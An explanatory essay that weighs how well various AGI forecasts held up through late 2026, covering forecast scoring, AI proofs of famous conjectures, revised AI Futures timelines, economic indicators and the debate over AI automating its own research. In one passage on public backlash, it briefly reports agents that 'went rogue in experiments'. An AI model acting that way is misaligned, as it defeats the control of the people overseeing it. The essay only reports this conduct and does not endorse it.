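Marcus's forecast is harder to mark because he gave only an approximate probability. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring the difference between it and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose Marcus's "almost zero" means 1 percent, and one of Klein's callers meant 70 percent.

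| By March 2028 | Marcus's score | The caller's score |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| AGI doesn't arrive | 0.0001 | 0.49 |

On average, Marcus would score better than a confident insider if the true chance was below about 35 percent, which is halfway between their forecasts. So he could expect to do better even if "almost zero" was too low. But he would score worse on average than someone who had said 20 percent if the true chance was above about 10 percent, and by late 2026 few forecasters would have put it lower than that.

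Marcus accepted Buchanan's definition, so the two sides agree on what would count as AGI, though they may still dispute how reliably a system must do a task before it counts as able to do it. Marcus gave technical reasons, most of which have since weakened. Someone who says "almost zero" about a fast-moving technology is also predicting three years without surprises, but AI was surprising people again within a year.

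### From GPT-5 to the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the first big event after the columns. It favoured the sceptics, because people who had expected a leap were disappointed. According to Read, that year's excitement reached its low point with this release. In September 2025, Klein's callers would have looked rash, and Marcus's predictions would have seemed to be holding up.

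Coding agents changed the mood at the beginning of 2026. These programs take a request in ordinary language, then plan and carry out the task in many steps. The most popular was Claude Code, made by Anthropic, which also released Claude Cowork, a version for general office work. Read, who can't really code, used Claude to build a small program that gathers material for his weekly newsletter. He found it extremely impressive, but he thought it would save him only about ten minutes a week. A reader who worked in the tech industry doubted that agents had sped up software engineering at all, since writing code is only one part of it.

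Read thought the excitement was partly deserved but would fade as people discovered agents' limits and got used to their abilities. He noticed that people were saying "AGI" less than they had a year earlier, even though the technology now fit the term much better. He thought opinion was slowly converging on the view that AI was "transformative but not apocalyptic".

That convergence didn't last. Seven months later Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era, and within days an AI system had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The main results of that autumn were:

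- **September.** AI produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found it in 88 hours.
- **Early November.** A research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computers. It did so by the third day, according to Linford (2026), in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles*.
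- **20 November.** A mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about how the prime numbers are spread out. Williams calls it perhaps the most famous open problem in all of mathematics and thinks the proof might be the field's most important advance in a century.

These results largely refute the old argument that AI only repackages what people have already written. They are weaker evidence that AI can do almost any cognitive task, because proofs are unusually easy to check. A system that fails 999 times out of 1,000 can still prove a theorem if a computer discards the failures, but an accountant or a nurse can't work with that failure rate.

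The backlash against AI in 2026 differed from the slump Read had predicted, because many people were frightened or angry rather than losing interest in agents. The New Yorker Radio Hour's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* mentions opposition to data centres in the midterm elections, agents that went rogue in experiments, and constant talk of job losses and even human extinction. Linford's newsletter put the Nasdaq 100's loss after votes on data centres at about $1.8 trillion, and investors were plainly worried about local opposition to them. In the same weeks, Anthropic went public and became one of the world's largest companies. Read's forecast runs until early 2027, so it could still come true.

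### The forecasters change their dates

The AI Futures Project publishes its revised forecasts with reasons, so readers can see how the year's events changed the views of professional AI forecasters.

In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for an "automated coder" in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. They use the term for AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he reduced the length of the tasks he thought an automated coder would need to complete 80 percent of the time, from three years to one. If the doubling time holds steady at four months, that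 change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Four months later, the dates had hardly moved. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) mainly added new methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their preferred method takes the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, subtracts one, and extends the trend in the result. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the result is 0.5. Two doublings raise it to 2, which means that engineers work three times as fast.

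Then in early November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November.

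On 10 November they announced that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that before 2028 AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, a much higher bar than Buchanan's. They had extended the recent trends in several ways. Their own model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. A simpler projection, based on how well AI chooses which experiments to run, gave July or September. The latest date, mid-2028, came from projecting how much people who work in AI say it speeds them up.

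Several of these methods use METR's estimate or figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near the bottom of that range would make the revision much harder to justify. People's reports of how much AI helps them can also be badly wrong, as METR's trial with programmers showed in 2025. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic, and say they published quickly at the risk of errors.

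In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts now thought superintelligence might arrive as early as 2027.

The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody substantially slowing development on purpose. That seemed a safe assumption in 2025, but less so by the end of November 2026. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a report that Anthropic had delayed training its next model over safety concerns and introduced a two-week wait before AI could work on improving itself. OpenAI had also called for a slower pace, without giving specifics. As Klein reported it, his callers' forecast of two to three years had no such condition. If AGI takes longer than that because companies slow down, their forecast will have been wrong even if they judged the technology correctly.

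### The slower economy

In 2023, Klein warned that AI would improve faster and faster and that society wouldn't keep up. The first part of his warning has held up very well. Williams cites measurements showing that the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. Task length grows a little over threefold a year at the slower rate and eightfold to sixteenfold at the faster one.

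The economic figures show nothing like this:

- **Productivity.** Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (November 2026). That is at the low end of its range over the previous two years.
- **Adoption.** A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms.
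- **Daily use.** In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 16 percent of employees said they used AI at work every day.
- **Profits.** In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Even a very useful product barely shows in national figures while most people seldom use it, which helps explain the gap. Suppose AI saves its daily users, who are 16 percent of employees, a tenth of their working time, and nobody else benefits. The total saving would be 1.6 percent of all working time, spread over the several years in which those users took up AI.

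In an August 2026 interview summarised in Chinese by Huxiu's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), Altman recalled expecting GPT-4 to upend the software industry immediately. It didn't, because people kept buying from the same companies and working in the same ways. He thought this inertia made the transition smoother, but admitted that everyone had been too optimistic about timing. He still copies and pastes by hand, although he has AI that should make this unnecessary.

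Halperin thinks real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation, are the best place to look for signs of AGI. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and companies with better prospects want to borrow more. Less saving and more borrowing both push rates up. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real rates. If investors expected the growth of 10 percent or more that some AI executives talk about, real rates would be near 10 percent.

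They are nowhere near that. Real rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes only some of this to spending on data centres. He also cites a paper in which Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, two economists at MIT, found that long-term government bond yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases. That would suggest investors were usually a little disappointed. Halperin himself forecasts a boom over the next five years like that of the dot-com years, "but twice as fast and twice as hard".

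Interest rates reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong. Halperin's market reflects the views of the general public, one of the groups that most underestimated AI in Todd's comparison of forecasters. Buchanan's definition also doesn't include economic growth, so AGI could exist for some time before it affected any of these figures. But Klein thought AGI was urgent because change would come too fast for people to handle. So far, that has happened far more in mathematics and computer security than in the ordinary economy.

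### Direction, speed and scale

Erdil is a good test of how much the events of 2026 should change someone's forecast, because he works at a leading AI company and knows those events well. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median date for full automation as 2040. He disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the AI research and find ways to get more out of the same computers and roughly the same data. The improved systems then find further improvements, and a decade of progress might take six months.

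Erdil doesn't think the evidence is good enough to expect this. He puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent over the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. The answer depends largely on whether better ideas are enough to keep the loop going, or whether it soon needs more chips, experiments and real-world data. METR's estimate shows that AI is already helping a great deal with research, but progress could still slow once the easy improvements run out.

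Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he thought they would. Both considered the situation serious enough to need a plan, even at Erdil's odds. Erdil's 2040 is a date for full automation, not for AGI in Buchanan's sense. Full automation presumably includes physical work, and AI could do almost any cognitive task well before robots can do everything else.

Williams's essay of 22 November offers the most useful way to judge which of the believers' claims have held up. He divides their position into three claims: that AI will soon automate the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. Each claim is partly about direction and partly about speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments count only against the speed and scale. AI may improve itself more slowly than believers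 expect, superintelligence may be less powerful and more uneven, and the world may take longer to change.

Williams says he is broadly sympathetic to this sort of scepticism, partly because extraordinary events are rare, so a forecast of the largest and fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. But he finds none of the sceptical arguments decisive, and concludes that sceptics must accept that the believers may be right and that this possibility should weigh heavily in public decisions. He also notes that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well, which is evidence about the speed of AI progress as well as its direction.

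A prediction without a speed is hard to get wrong, so being right about direction is still a modest achievement. Someone who said in 1960 that computers would become enormously important was right, but couldn't have told a school when to start teaching programming. On Williams's account, Klein and Roose were right to tell readers that AI was heading somewhere important and that dismissing it was a mistake. His argument supports "two to three years" much less, because that is a claim about speed. Erdil and Kokotajlo agree about the direction, but one expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the other's median for full automation is 2040.
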